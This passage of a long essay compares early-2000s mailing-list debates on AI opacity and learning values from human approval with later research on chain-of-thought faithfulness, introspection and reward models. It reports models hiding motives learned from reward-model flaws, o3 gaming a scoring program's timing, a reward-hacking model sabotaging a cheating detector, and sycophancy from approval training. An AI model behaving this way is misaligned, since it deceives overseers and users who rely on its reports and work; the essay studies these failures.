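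Mahoney's estimate of computing power was too low for the same reason. In November 2006 he thought that an adult-level language model would fit on a PC and take three years to train there. Small models do fit on a PC, but training the largest Llama 3.1 model took about 31 million hours of processor time, equivalent to about 3,500 years on one of the specialised chips Meta used.

In November 2023, seventeen years after the debate, Mahoney told the AGI list that his compression benchmark was producing results, since the best programs now used neural networks like those in language models. The leading program had 200 million weights and compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 107 megabytes, or 0.86 bits per character. That is below the one bit per character he had estimated for English, although Wikipedia's formatting codes make the file easier to compress. A network trained only on that gigabyte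 is still far from passing the Turing test. Mahoney nevertheless kept to his old number and suggested that the ideal network for the task would have a billion weights, one for each bit of compressed text.

The growth in training text also affects what counts as opaque under Mahoney's definition. In 2006, the alternative to looking inside the machine was to edit about a thousand books, which its makers could search and, with patience, read. Fifteen trillion tokens is about 60,000 gigabytes, or 60,000 lifetimes of language by his reckoning, and nobody has read it all. If the source of a false belief is too hard to find in the training data, even a crude tool for looking inside the network may work better than searching the text. The network would then no longer be opaque by his definition, although its makers might still understand very little of it.

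## Whether a system's own explanations could replace inspection

Ratcliff didn't expect people to read an AGI's knowledge unaided. In the November 2006 debate he insisted that the machine must be able to describe its own activity in general terms. For example, someone might show it a picture of leaves and ask whether they were safe to pick. It would give its answer in a readable form and reconsider if the person told it that a step was wrong. He expected business users to demand this, and said that he wouldn't trust an AI's conclusions blindly himself.

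Mahoney agreed that an AGI would explain itself, but he didn't think its explanations would help anyone debug it. He told Ratcliff that "any explanation will be based on the language model" and that the internal workings would stay opaque. His example was the question "Why did you turn left here?" and the answer "Because I need gas." The answer leaves out the gap in the traffic, the fuel gauge on empty and the fact that turning the wheel anticlockwise turns the car left, because the driver can assume the listener knows these things. It also leaves out the nerve signals between the driver's eyes and arms, because the driver couldn't describe them.

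An explanation can leave out all of this and still be faithful. If the driver would have gone straight on with a full tank, he turned because he needed gas. But he might have turned out of habit and thought of the fuel only when asked. He would give the same answer either way, and the passenger could find out which was true only by filling the tank and seeing whether he still turned. In most of the later experiments on AI explanations, researchers similarly change a possible cause and check whether the answer and the explanation change with it.

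A self-explanation is a system's own account of its reasons. Inspection means someone else examines the system's internal state, with or without tools, and doesn't have to rely on that account. Ratcliff wanted both and didn't always separate them. In another thread, Ratcliff told Loosemore that people must be able to print out a system's calculated values, which counts as inspection because a printout copies the values straight from memory.

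### A program that printed its rules

Ratcliff had good reason to think that machines could explain themselves, because expert systems had done so since the 1970s. One of the best known was MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on infections. MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying a bacterium. It looked for rules whose conclusions identified one, then made establishing the conditions of those rules its new goals. It recorded every goal, every rule it tried and why any rule failed.

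*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, prints a session in which MYCIN prompts the doctor to say whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY, and MYCIN displays rule 37 in English. MYCIN has already established that the organism is a gram-negative rod that can live with or without oxygen. If the patient did not catch it in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8 on a scale that ends at 1) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of gut bacteria. Typing WHY again moves up the record of MYCIN's reasoning to the next goal, identifying the organism, while HOW moves down the record. When the doctor asks how MYCIN established the oxygen requirement, it cites rule 27, and when the doctor asks about the gram stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question.

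These explanations were faithful because MYCIN took them from the same rules and record that produced its advice. If a programmer changed rule 37, the advice and the explanation changed together. Translating the rules into English was easy because the programmers had built every rule from a set of 60 basic functions and written a sentence template for each function. The one exception was the code that chose which rules to try. The explanation routines did not read that code. Programmers had instead written what they knew about it into the routines, so a later change to the code could have made some explanations false.

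*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective on the project, supports Ratcliff's point about users. In a survey of 200 physicians, good explanations were the most important requirement for a program that gives clinical advice. The explanation feature had started as a debugging command that showed programmers the current rule in computer code. The team then realised that doctors could use it too if the rule appeared in English.

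Even a faithful explanation did not always satisfy people. MYCIN could explain its advice only in terms of the knowledge it used, and it could apply its rules without containing the reasons they were true. A student who asked why rule 37 was true would get no answer, because the experts who knew the medical reason had never entered it.

### An addition with the wrong explanation

A computer can also record everything a neural network does. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the record would include about 405 billion multiplications for each token of text, but no rules that a template could turn into English. When a user asks such a model for its reasons, it generates an explanation one token at a time, like any other text, after training on a huge number of explanations that people wrote. The explanation may or may not depend on the calculation it describes.

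Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a case where they don't match. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. Their method traces the calculation through a simplified copy of the network. It revealed two processes running in parallel:

- One estimated the size of the answer. It combined "something near 36" with "something near 60" and concluded that the sum was near 92.
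- The other worked out the last digit. It had in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and the model answered 95. When the researchers asked how it got this, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They repeated the trace on this conversation and found the same two processes as before.

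The model had learned to explain addition from people's descriptions of how they do it, but training had separately shaped the method it used to add. This is close to what Mahoney expected. The method isn't unique to Claude, since *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports the same kinds of internal features in a small Llama model.

The false explanation would be harmless to a child learning to add, because carrying the 1 is a correct method. But it would mislead a developer trying to find out why the model sometimes got sums wrong, who would look for a faulty carrying step that didn't exist. A single example can't show how often models give false explanations, and this one covers only an explanation given after the answer.

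### Reasoning that comes before the answer

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. A model's next word depends on all the text so far, so the written steps can affect the answer. An explanation written afterwards can't have caused the answer, although it may still describe the cause correctly.

Lindsey and colleagues compared an honest chain of thought with a dishonest one. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, it wrote that the square root of 64 is 8, and the trace showed that it really had calculated this. The other problem involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5. The model can't calculate this cosine directly. The researchers told it that a person had worked out the problem by hand and got 4. It then gave the cosine as 0.8, and the trace showed that it had divided 4 by 5 to find a value that would lead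 to the person's answer. (The cosine is actually about 0.755.)

The researchers could confirm the difference without looking inside the model, by changing the person's suggested answer in both problems. In the cosine problem, the model changed its working each time to reach the new answer, while in the square-root problem it always got 8.

Planting a hint makes it possible to run this kind of test on thousands of questions. Researchers at Anthropic introduced the method in 2025, and Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, applied it to 12 models whose weights are public. Young added misleading hints to 498 multiple-choice questions. Some hints gave a professor's opinion, for instance, and others contained leaked information. In 10,506 cases the model chose the wrong answer that the hint pointed to. Young then searched the model's reasoning and its final answer separately for words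 related to the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked":

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer does not |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning does not | 0.5% | 11.8% |

The answers did not mention the hint in about two-thirds of these cases. In about one case in eight, neither the answer nor the reasoning mentioned it. The results varied widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in its reasoning 93% of the time, but in none of its 819 answers. The models were most open about following a professor, which they mentioned in both the reasoning and the answer 59% of the time.

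The figures come from a crude keyword search, which misses paraphrases and counts words like "pattern" or "source" even when the model uses them for something else. Such false matches are more likely in reasoning thousands of words long than in a short answer. The 10,506 cases also include some in which the model would have chosen the same wrong answer without a hint. Young reports elsewhere that the choice of classifier can change measured faithfulness by up to 30 percentage points. These problems probably don't account for the whole gap between reasoning and answers, but they make the exact percentages less reliable.

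Some influences on a model's answer are missing from its written reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which changing the order of the options in multiple-choice questions reduced accuracy by up to 36%. The models' reasoning never mentioned the order and instead justified whatever answer they had chosen.

Reasoning can also be unfaithful when nobody has planted anything. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) collected solutions in which a model had covered a gap with a plainly illogical step. The researchers asked each model, in a separate session, to check its own work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged a bad step in all 13 of its solutions where people had confirmed one. The researchers took such results as a sign that the strongest models know when they are being illogical. But Claude also flagged 40 of its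 other 56 solutions, so it caught the confirmed errors partly because it flagged most solutions.

### Whether the answer depends on the written steps

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three written steps. They put an error into one step, such as changing a 2 to a 7, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. If the model followed the error to a wrong answer, the written step had affected the result.

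The main tests used Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model. It followed the planted error in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning problems. Without planted errors, its accuracy on these questions was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, so it relied more on the written steps where it was less accurate.

The comparison is not quite fair, because the mathematics questions had numerical errors and the others had errors in words. Jia and Mu therefore ran further tests. Errors in words carried through in only 6.5% of the easy mathematics cases, while numerical errors carried through in 64.5% of cases on harder arithmetic. They concluded that difficulty matters far more than the kind of error. But their figures suggest that the kind of error matters too, because in the original test, errors in words carried through at rates of only 19% to 24% on three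 computational tasks, including the harder arithmetic.

A model that recovers from an error planted in its reasoning may still have been using that reasoning. An accountant who finds a 7 in her notes where the receipt has a 2 will use the 2, but that doesn't mean she never uses her notes. The low figure for easy mathematics shows only that the model had another way to reach the answer, which it often lacked on hard problems.

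This fits earlier research, reported in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), which found that a model's reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. A network can do only a fixed amount of calculation per token, so if a problem needs more, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them later. On easier problems, some of the reasoning is "performative", meaning the model keeps writing after it has settled on an answer.

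Written reasoning is therefore most informative on hard tasks, which are also where dangerous plans would probably be. Jia and Mu are more pessimistic, arguing that the text gives a monitor no useful information on easy tasks, and that on hard ones errors spread before the monitor can intervene. The second point doesn't follow if the monitor reads the reasoning before anyone acts on the answer. A company could delay a payment or a software change until the check was complete, although this would be slow and expensive for an AI that takes thousands of actions an hour.

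### Whether a model can report its own state

Mahoney also thought that an explanation could not draw on the system's internal workings. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this by changing a model's internal state and asking whether it noticed anything. Lindsey first recorded the activations, the numbers that pass between the network's layers, when the model read "Tell me about bread". He then subtracted the average for other words:

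bread vector = activations for "bread" − average activations for other words

Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations during another conversation makes the model more likely to talk about bread. Lindsey told the model that he might inject a "thought" in this way and asked whether it detected one. A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes, named the concept correctly, and reported the injection before using the word. Without the last condition, the model might have worked out the answer by reading its own output.

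Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. The production models made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection. Injections didn't make the model say yes more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias toward yes doesn't explain the results. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model wrote that it detected no injected thought and that the ocean remained calm.

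A positive report was therefore good evidence of an injection, but a negative one meant little. Suppose that half of all trials contain an injection, that the model reports 20% of them and that it never reports one that isn't there. After a negative report, the chance that there was an injection is still:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.44

If an AI detected its own plans this unreliably, its statement that it has no hidden plan would be similarly weak evidence, even if it was trying to be honest.

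Another of Lindsey's experiments tested explanations of past behaviour. He inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense and then asked about it. The model normally called the word an accident. If he had also injected the bread vector into its activations before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its explanation depended on its earlier internal state, which is more than Mahoney allowed for, but it was false because Lindsey had written the word himself.

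These abilities are limited and may be fairly shallow. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed one. The models may have invented much of what they wrote about how an injected thought felt. However, the two most capable models in the study did best, so the ability may improve. Macar, Yang and colleagues found in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that the ability comes mostly from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Developers may therefore be able to strengthen it, but they may also weaken it by accident.

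### Explanations that people can check

People can often use an explanation without knowing whether it is faithful. If an AI identifies a plant as poison ivy because it has three leaflets on each stalk, Ratcliff can count the leaflets and look the plant up in a field guide. If he tells the AI that it has miscounted, it can give a better answer. Neither depends on how the AI reached its first conclusion. Likewise, a mathematical proof is valid if every step follows, however its author found it.

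Faithfulness matters when people use an AI's explanation to predict what it will do next. Suppose a bank's AI rejects a loan application and gives low income as the reason. The applicant's income may be too low, but the bank also needs to know whether the AI would have accepted someone with the same income and a different name. The bank can find out by changing one detail of the application at a time. *Position* (2026), a position paper on self-consistency, recommends tests of this kind and also proposes using the results to train models, so that their reasons match their behaviour more often. This would make explanations better at predicting behaviour, but only in situations similar to those the developers thought to test.

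Relying on a system's own explanations also assumes that its developers want the true reason to come out. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known flaws in a reward model, a network that scores answers during training. They also penalised it for mentioning those flaws, and it learned to hide its motive when asked. One of the supposed flaws was a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself, and the model added such verses. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature inside the model that represented the flaws. It was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the conversation format. In one example, suppressing the features related to the flaws cut the probability that the model would start an extra verse from about 48% to 12%.

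In this case inspection revealed a motive that the model's own explanations concealed. But the researchers already knew the motive, because their colleagues had put it there. Someone auditing an ordinary model would not have that knowledge. Lindsey and colleagues also estimated that their method gave them a satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

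## Whether values could be learned from human approval

The reward model in Samuel Marks's experiment closely resembles a proposal Bill Hibbard made on the lists. He wanted a machine to learn from people what human happiness looks like, then learn to act in ways that produce more of it. In May 2003 Yudkowsky replied that a powerful AI could satisfy such a value by filling space with tiny figures of happy people. When they argued about it again in June 2006, Hibbard answered that no AI could be intelligent enough to do this and still mistake the figures for people.

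### One known value in an opaque mind

Hibbard's plan relied on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and changes its behaviour to get more reward. The hardest part is the credit assignment problem, working out which of many earlier actions led to a much later reward. Hibbard thought brains had evolved reasoning to solve this problem by simulating the world and predicting where each action would lead. In December 2002 he told Yudkowsky on SL4 that Yudkowsky was mistaking him for a behaviourist like B. F. Skinner because Yudkowsky was leaving out this use of reasoning.

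Hibbard had published the plan in a computer graphics journal in 2001. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. The builders would then hard-wire the result into a more intelligent machine as its innate values, so that it was rewarded for human happiness and punished for unhappiness. This machine would also learn to predict future happiness, much as investors' programs predict share prices.

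Hibbard brought the idea to the lists in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), an attack on the Singularity Institute's plans that he posted to SL4 and the AGI list on 9 May. He called for government regulation and complained that the guidelines used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them. He also objected that only a superintelligence could work out what *Creating Friendly AI* meant by Friendliness. Until then, the AI would need some other value to guide its learning, and the institute had left that to the programmers.

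On 11 May Hibbard wrote that the institute was trying to ensure safety by controlling how an AI reasons about itself, whereas he thought an AI's makers should make its reasoning accurate and control only its values. Two weeks later, on SL4, he said that nobody could trace or predict an AI's detailed thoughts, but that people could predict it would try to satisfy its values. On this view, the makers did not need to understand the rest of the AI's mind, but they had to be right about its values.

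In his reply of 10 May, Yudkowsky had already named this as the weak point. He was less afraid of powerful people choosing selfish values than of someone getting the definitions wrong, so that the AI did something its makers hadn't intended. He admitted that his own theory was incomplete. He said that to work, it would have to describe Friendliness entirely in terms of things that physically exist, information that reaches the AI's senses, and computations the AI knows how to perform.

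### Drugs and mannequins

A subscriber called Durant worried that an AI devoted to human happiness might simply drug everyone. Hibbard answered on 16 May that drugs make people happy only in the short term and that an intelligent AI would learn this. Reinforcement learning has a standard way to express the difference. If r₀ is today's reward, r₁ tomorrow's and so on, the value of an action is:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

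Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts. Suppose a drug is worth 10 today and −2 on every later day, while a good friend is worth 1 every day. If γ is 0.5, the drug is worth 8 in total and the friend 2. If γ is 0.9, the drug is worth −8 and the friend 10, so a far-sighted AI chooses the friend.

But this depends on the drug wearing off. A drug that was worth 10 every day for ever would have a value of 100, and nothing in Hibbard's scheme would count against it as long as people kept smiling. On 29 May, Hibbard repeated on SL4 that the recogniser should learn from faces, voices and body language, and that experts in human behaviour should train it. Yudkowsky replied the same day that an imaginary drug called "euphoride" would satisfy the recogniser, as would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He said the AI would seem to work perfectly until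 it could replace people with mannequins, and that nobody would see the failure coming.

Hibbard answered the next morning that Yudkowsky was describing a simple reflex. He argued that an intelligent mind would learn that family, food, freedom and friends make people happy, and that loneliness and addiction don't. A baby first loves its mother for warmth and milk, then learns to value much else about her. He added that he enjoyed hearing happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of giving her drugs or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

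Like Loosemore's story about shouting at his son, this example assumes the motive it is meant to explain. A tape recording wouldn't satisfy Hibbard because he already cares about his wife as well as the sound of her voice. A machine rewarded only for the sound would learn that her friends, health and freedom tend to produce it, and would value them for that reason. If it found an easier way to produce the sound, it would stop valuing them.

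His other, stronger point was that Yudkowsky's argument would work against any value defined by what a machine can sense. That is true, and it applies to Yudkowsky as well. Yudkowsky had said that a finished theory would have to rest on sensory information and computations, so neither man had a definition that avoided the problem.

### Networks that learn the wrong lesson

In June 2006 Yudkowsky asked several mailing lists to comment on a draft book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky 2006). In it, he quoted Hibbard's 2001 plan as an example of what not to do and asked whether a superintelligence with the values in that plan would leave the galaxy "tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". The argument that followed ran on SL4, the AGI list and extropy-chat (the successor to the Extropians list).

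Besides the smiley-face example, the chapter told a story about the US Army. In the story, researchers collected 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees without tanks. They trained a neural network on half of each set, and it then sorted the other 100 photographs perfectly. But when the Pentagon tried it on new photographs, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

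The perfect score showed that the network had learned something, because guessing would get all 100 right only about once in 10³⁰ attempts. But the weather differed in the same way in both halves of the collection, so the test couldn't show which difference the network was using.

The story is probably false. Gwern Branwen, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected dozens of versions and found that they contradict one another. They disagree about whether the tanks appear on cloudy or sunny days, and in some the network instead learns the time of day or a difference in how two rolls of film were developed. The earliest printed version Branwen found is from 1992, by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, who called the story a "legend". Hubert dropped that word when he retold the story in a book the same year.

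Branwen also found a real project from the early 1960s, in which Laveen Kanal and Neal Randall trained a simple network to find tanks in aerial photographs. It worked well enough for the army to classify the final reports, and earlier work on the project had used a method that removes differences in overall brightness. The legend probably began when the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked a speculative question about such research at a conference. Yudkowsky never vouched for the story, and in *Magical Categories*, a 2008 blog post returning to the debate, he said it "might or might not be fact".

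Branwen thinks people should cite real cases of this kind of error instead, and John Zech and colleagues published one in 2018. They trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two sources. About 34% of the X-rays from one source showed pneumonia, against 1% from the other. A network could identify an X-ray's source more than 99.9% of the time, so a network trained to detect pneumonia could do well partly by recognising the source. Given one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, the trained network rated the one with pneumonia as more likely to have it about 93% of the time for X-rays from the original sources, but only 82% of the time for X-rays from a third.

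Yudkowsky's chapter also suggests why builders might miss such an error. He wrote that neural networks are opaque, since the user has no idea how they make their decisions, and "cannot easily be rendered unopaque". The people who had spent decades improving them had not been thinking about Friendly AI. He feared that the field would fill with powerful, mature techniques that could only produce unfriendly AI, and that researchers would have to redo thirty years of work. MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* quotes a later passage in which he and Bostrom made the same complaint about complicated networks and recommended decision trees and Bayesian networks as more transparent.

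The word "easily" has become more important since then. In 2016 Marco Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed 27 students some of its answers, including mistakes. Ten students trusted it, and 12 suspected that it was using snow. The researchers then showed the students which parts of each picture had most affected the answer, which they had found by hiding parts and checking whether the answer changed. After that, only three students trusted the classifier, and 25 mentioned snow. So within ten years people had found a fairly easy remedy for errors like the one in the tank story. It works because snow is a visible part of the picture, but whatever makes a language model prefer one plan to another is rarely visible in this way.

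### Telling things apart and sorting them

On 5 June Hibbard objected that he had never proposed using networks like the army's. He also said that anyone able to build a superintelligence could build a recogniser more accurate than a person, and that tiny pictures would not fool it. Yudkowsky replied the next day that the problem was general. He said that a network the size of a galaxy would have made the same mistake about the tanks, and that people would call it foolish only because they knew which answer they wanted.

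Yudkowsky made the point most clearly on 12 June, when he distinguished telling things apart from sorting them the way someone else wants. Any computer can tell a smiling person from a molecular smiley face, because the two images contain different numbers, but it may still put both in the "good" pile. In his example, an AI learns from three smiling people marked "plus" and 12 dogs, cats, boats and cars marked "minus". It later encounters galaxies, nanofactories and smiley faces. A rule that counts only smiling people as good fits all 15 training examples, and so does a rule that also counts smiley faces.

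Labeled examples alone leave open many ways to sort the remaining cases. Ten black or white pixels can form 1,024 different pictures, which can be sorted into two piles in 2¹⁰²⁴ ways. If a trainer labels 100 of the pictures, 2⁹²⁴ of those ways still fit every label. The learner needs some other basis for choosing among them, and a more powerful computer doesn't by itself make it choose the one the trainer has in mind.

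On 15 June Hibbard replied that people constantly rely on one another to classify things the same way, and nearly always agree about what is human. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent mind would learn this consensus if it were rewarded for agreeing with people. He also pointed out that reinforcement learning describes a problem that many algorithms might solve, so one bad algorithm could not discredit it. This was fair, but it also meant that he could not point to a particular algorithm that could avoid the error.

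### Whether a capable system can have the wrong target

Hibbard's argument has four steps:

1. An AI that could take over the galaxy would need a very accurate model of the world.
2. This model would include how people sort things, and people agree that a molecular smiley face is not a human being.
3. An AI that gets its reward for agreeing with people would use this knowledge.
4. The AI in Yudkowsky's example would therefore have to be brilliant and stupid at once.

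In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard called the last step a contradiction and accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to reason. Loosemore later wrote that he thought most laypeople would react as Hibbard did.

Yudkowsky's argument has different premises:

1. Many different rules fit any set of labelled examples.
2. Intelligence helps an AI to tell things apart and get what it wants, but doesn't determine which things it wants.
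3. A weak AI can't fill space with smiley faces, so its trainers never get the chance to mark them as wrong.
4. By the time it can, it is also too powerful for anyone to correct.

Hibbard and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether an AI that knows what people mean will act on it. Hibbard thought it would if its reward came from human agreement. But an AI receives only signals of agreement, and Yudkowsky suggested that it might fill the galaxy with tiny speakers playing "Yes! Good job!" instead of doing what people meant.

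Two of Hibbard's own statements count against him. In May 2003 he wrote that "values and intelligence are independent", to argue that a superintelligence could serve human happiness. If that is true, a superintelligence could also serve smiley faces. On 7 June 2006, he wrote that a fair test of his scheme should, among other conditions, have the AI value people after death at the maximally unhappy level, so that it would have no motive to kill unhappy people. Suppose three people's happiness is 8, 8 and −7, an average of 3. If the AI kills the third person and leaves him out, the average rises to 8. If he still counts, at the lowest level of −10, it falls to 2. The condition removes the motive to kill him, but it wouldn't be needed if the AI could be trusted to do what people meant.

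Experiments have since produced capable systems that pursued the wrong goal. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game where it ran and jumped through each level to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end, still skilfully avoiding the obstacles. Hibbard could fairly reply that this agent had no understanding of what its makers wanted. Putting the coin elsewhere in even a small share of the training levels made the agent much better at finding it.

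That reply doesn't work for OpenAI's model o3. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, tested o3 in 2025 and found that it cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks. When it had to write faster code, for instance, it found the answer the scoring program had already calculated, returned it, and stopped the program from timing it properly. METR then asked o3 ten times whether such behaviour fitted the designers' intentions, and it said no every time. It could classify the behaviour as people would, but it cheated anyway. On a larger set of software tasks it cheated in only 8 of 1,087 attempts, probably because it could not see how METR would score them.

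Hibbard was therefore right that a capable AI would learn what people mean, but wrong that this knowledge would make it pursue the right target. METR's result doesn't show that such an AI would take over anything, and Yudkowsky's last premise is still untested.

### Hibbard's two layers and today's reward models

By 2006 Hibbard had given up hard-wiring the recogniser. In a 2004 paper he proposed two sets of learning processes running side by side. One would learn to recognise people and their happiness, and be rewarded when the people it currently recognised agreed with it. The other would learn how to act, and be rewarded when the recogniser classified people as happy. He thought this would be safer because the recogniser could adapt as the world changed. Yudkowsky saw no important difference between this and the old plan.

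Developers of language models now use a similar arrangement. They have a model write two answers to the same question and ask a person which is better. They then train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score such that:

P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the reward model predicts that a person will prefer A 73% of the time. After training on many thousands of people's choices between two answers, it can score answers no person has seen. Developers then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model's weights so that its answers score higher.

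| | Hibbard's scheme (2004) | A typical reward model |
|---|---|---|
| What people judge | Whether someone is human and happy | Which answer is better |
| Who judges | Everyone the machine recognises as human | Paid raters, users and sometimes other AI models |
| What the first layer learns | To recognise happiness | To score answers |
| What rewards the second layer | People's happiness after it acts | The score of the answer it has just written |
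| When the first layer learns | All the time | Before the second layer is trained, sometimes with later updates |

The last row supports Hibbard. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained game-playing programs with a reward model that learned from people's choices between short video clips. When they stopped updating the reward model during training, the programs sometimes learned strange behaviour. In the table-tennis game Pong, one learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. If people keep judging new clips, they can mark such behaviour as wrong, which is why Hibbard wanted the recogniser to keep learning.

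Fresh judgements don't help if people can't see the mistake. OpenAI described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to pick up an object but learned to hold itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The people watching approved. This is a small, harmless version of Yudkowsky's mannequins, produced without a superintelligence.

Hibbard's version has a further difficulty. The recogniser is used to determine who counts as human, and it then learns from those people's agreement. If it wrongly left out a group of people, their objections would no longer count as evidence of the mistake. If it wrongly included mannequins that always said yes, their agreement would reinforce the error. Companies avoid this problem by choosing the raters themselves.

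Developers also limit how far the language model can go in pursuit of a high score. They usually train it to maximise:

score − β × (distance from the model before this training)

The constant β sets how strongly they penalise changes in its behaviour. They need this penalty because a reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those that people judged. In 2022 Leo Gao and colleagues measured what happens beyond that range. They let a large reward model stand in for human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. When they generated many answers and picked the one that a small model scored highest, the quality according to the large model roughly followed:

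quality = d × (a − b × d)

Here d measures how far the selection has moved from the model's ordinary answers, and a and b are constants. If a is 2 and b is 0.5, quality rises to 2 at d = 2, falls to 0 at d = 4, and is negative beyond that, although the small model's score keeps rising. Yudkowsky had predicted that a learned target would work well at first and fail under stronger pressure. But Gao and colleagues also found that larger reward models, and those trained on more judgements, allowed more improvement before quality fell. Yudkowsky had said that nobody could throw computing power at this problem, but it did help in this experiment.

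### What happened when companies trained on approval

Training on human approval has been a commercial success, which supports Hibbard. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models on the judgements of about 40 contractors. People preferred the answers of one of these models, with 1.3 billion weights, to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. Almost every popular chatbot has since been trained partly this way. Yudkowsky, who told Hibbard that reinforcement learning was "not the true Way", would hardly have expected it to make machines so much more helpful.

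The failures mostly come from the gap between what people approve of and what is good for them. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that training on human approval made a model better at convincing people without making it more accurate. Their judges had only a few minutes to check each answer. After the training, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and by 18 points on programming problems. This supports Yudkowsky, since the model had learned to make answers look good, and its judges couldn't tell them from answers that were good.

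OpenAI ran into the same gap on a much larger scale. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the standard model in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. It said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The update had done well in automated tests and user trials, and OpenAI had released it even though some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

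This supports Yudkowsky's claim that a system can learn the wrong target from human approval and still pass its tests. It doesn't fit his expectation that the failure would go unnoticed until it was too late, because users complained at once and OpenAI still had the old version. Hibbard could also say that a thumbs-up measures momentary pleasure, and he had asked for long-term happiness. But thumbs-up ratings are immediate and easy to collect, whereas nobody has a practical way to measure how an answer affects someone's life ten years later.

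A 2025 study suggests that human approval and good values can conflict. Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or harming someone. In experiments with about 1,600 people, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. A company that trained a model on those ratings would make it more flattering.

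Developers increasingly also reward models for passing automatic checks, such as tests of the code they write. A model can't flatter these checks as it might a human judge, but it can still learn to cheat them. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real tasks where cheating was possible. It learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they told it during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it cheated just as much, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

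Jan Betley and colleagues had found a similar effect, called emergent misalignment, in February 2025. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users insecure code without warning them. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. In about 20% of its answers to a selected set of these, it gave dangerous advice, for example, or said that AI should enslave people. The original model gave no such answers. In *Nature* in January 2026, they reported a figure of about 50% for GPT-4.1, a more capable model.

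This result partly supports both sides. Yudkowsky had warned that an AI might draw a different lesson from its examples than its trainers intended, and greater capability evidently did not make this less likely. But when the researchers changed the requests so that the user wanted insecure code for a computer security class, the same code had almost no such effect. The models apparently distinguished harm from teaching much as people do, which is the kind of consensus Hibbard expected an intelligent machine to learn.

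## Who should be able to inspect an AI project

In April 2025 ChatGPT's users could see that it had started flattering them, but they learned why only because OpenAI published an account of the training. Even if a company understood its AI perfectly, everyone else would depend on what the company chose to tell them. People on the lists proposed two remedies. Some wanted projects to publish their designs so that others could help and spot mistakes. Hibbard wanted government inspectors with the power to stop a project.

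### Publishing the design

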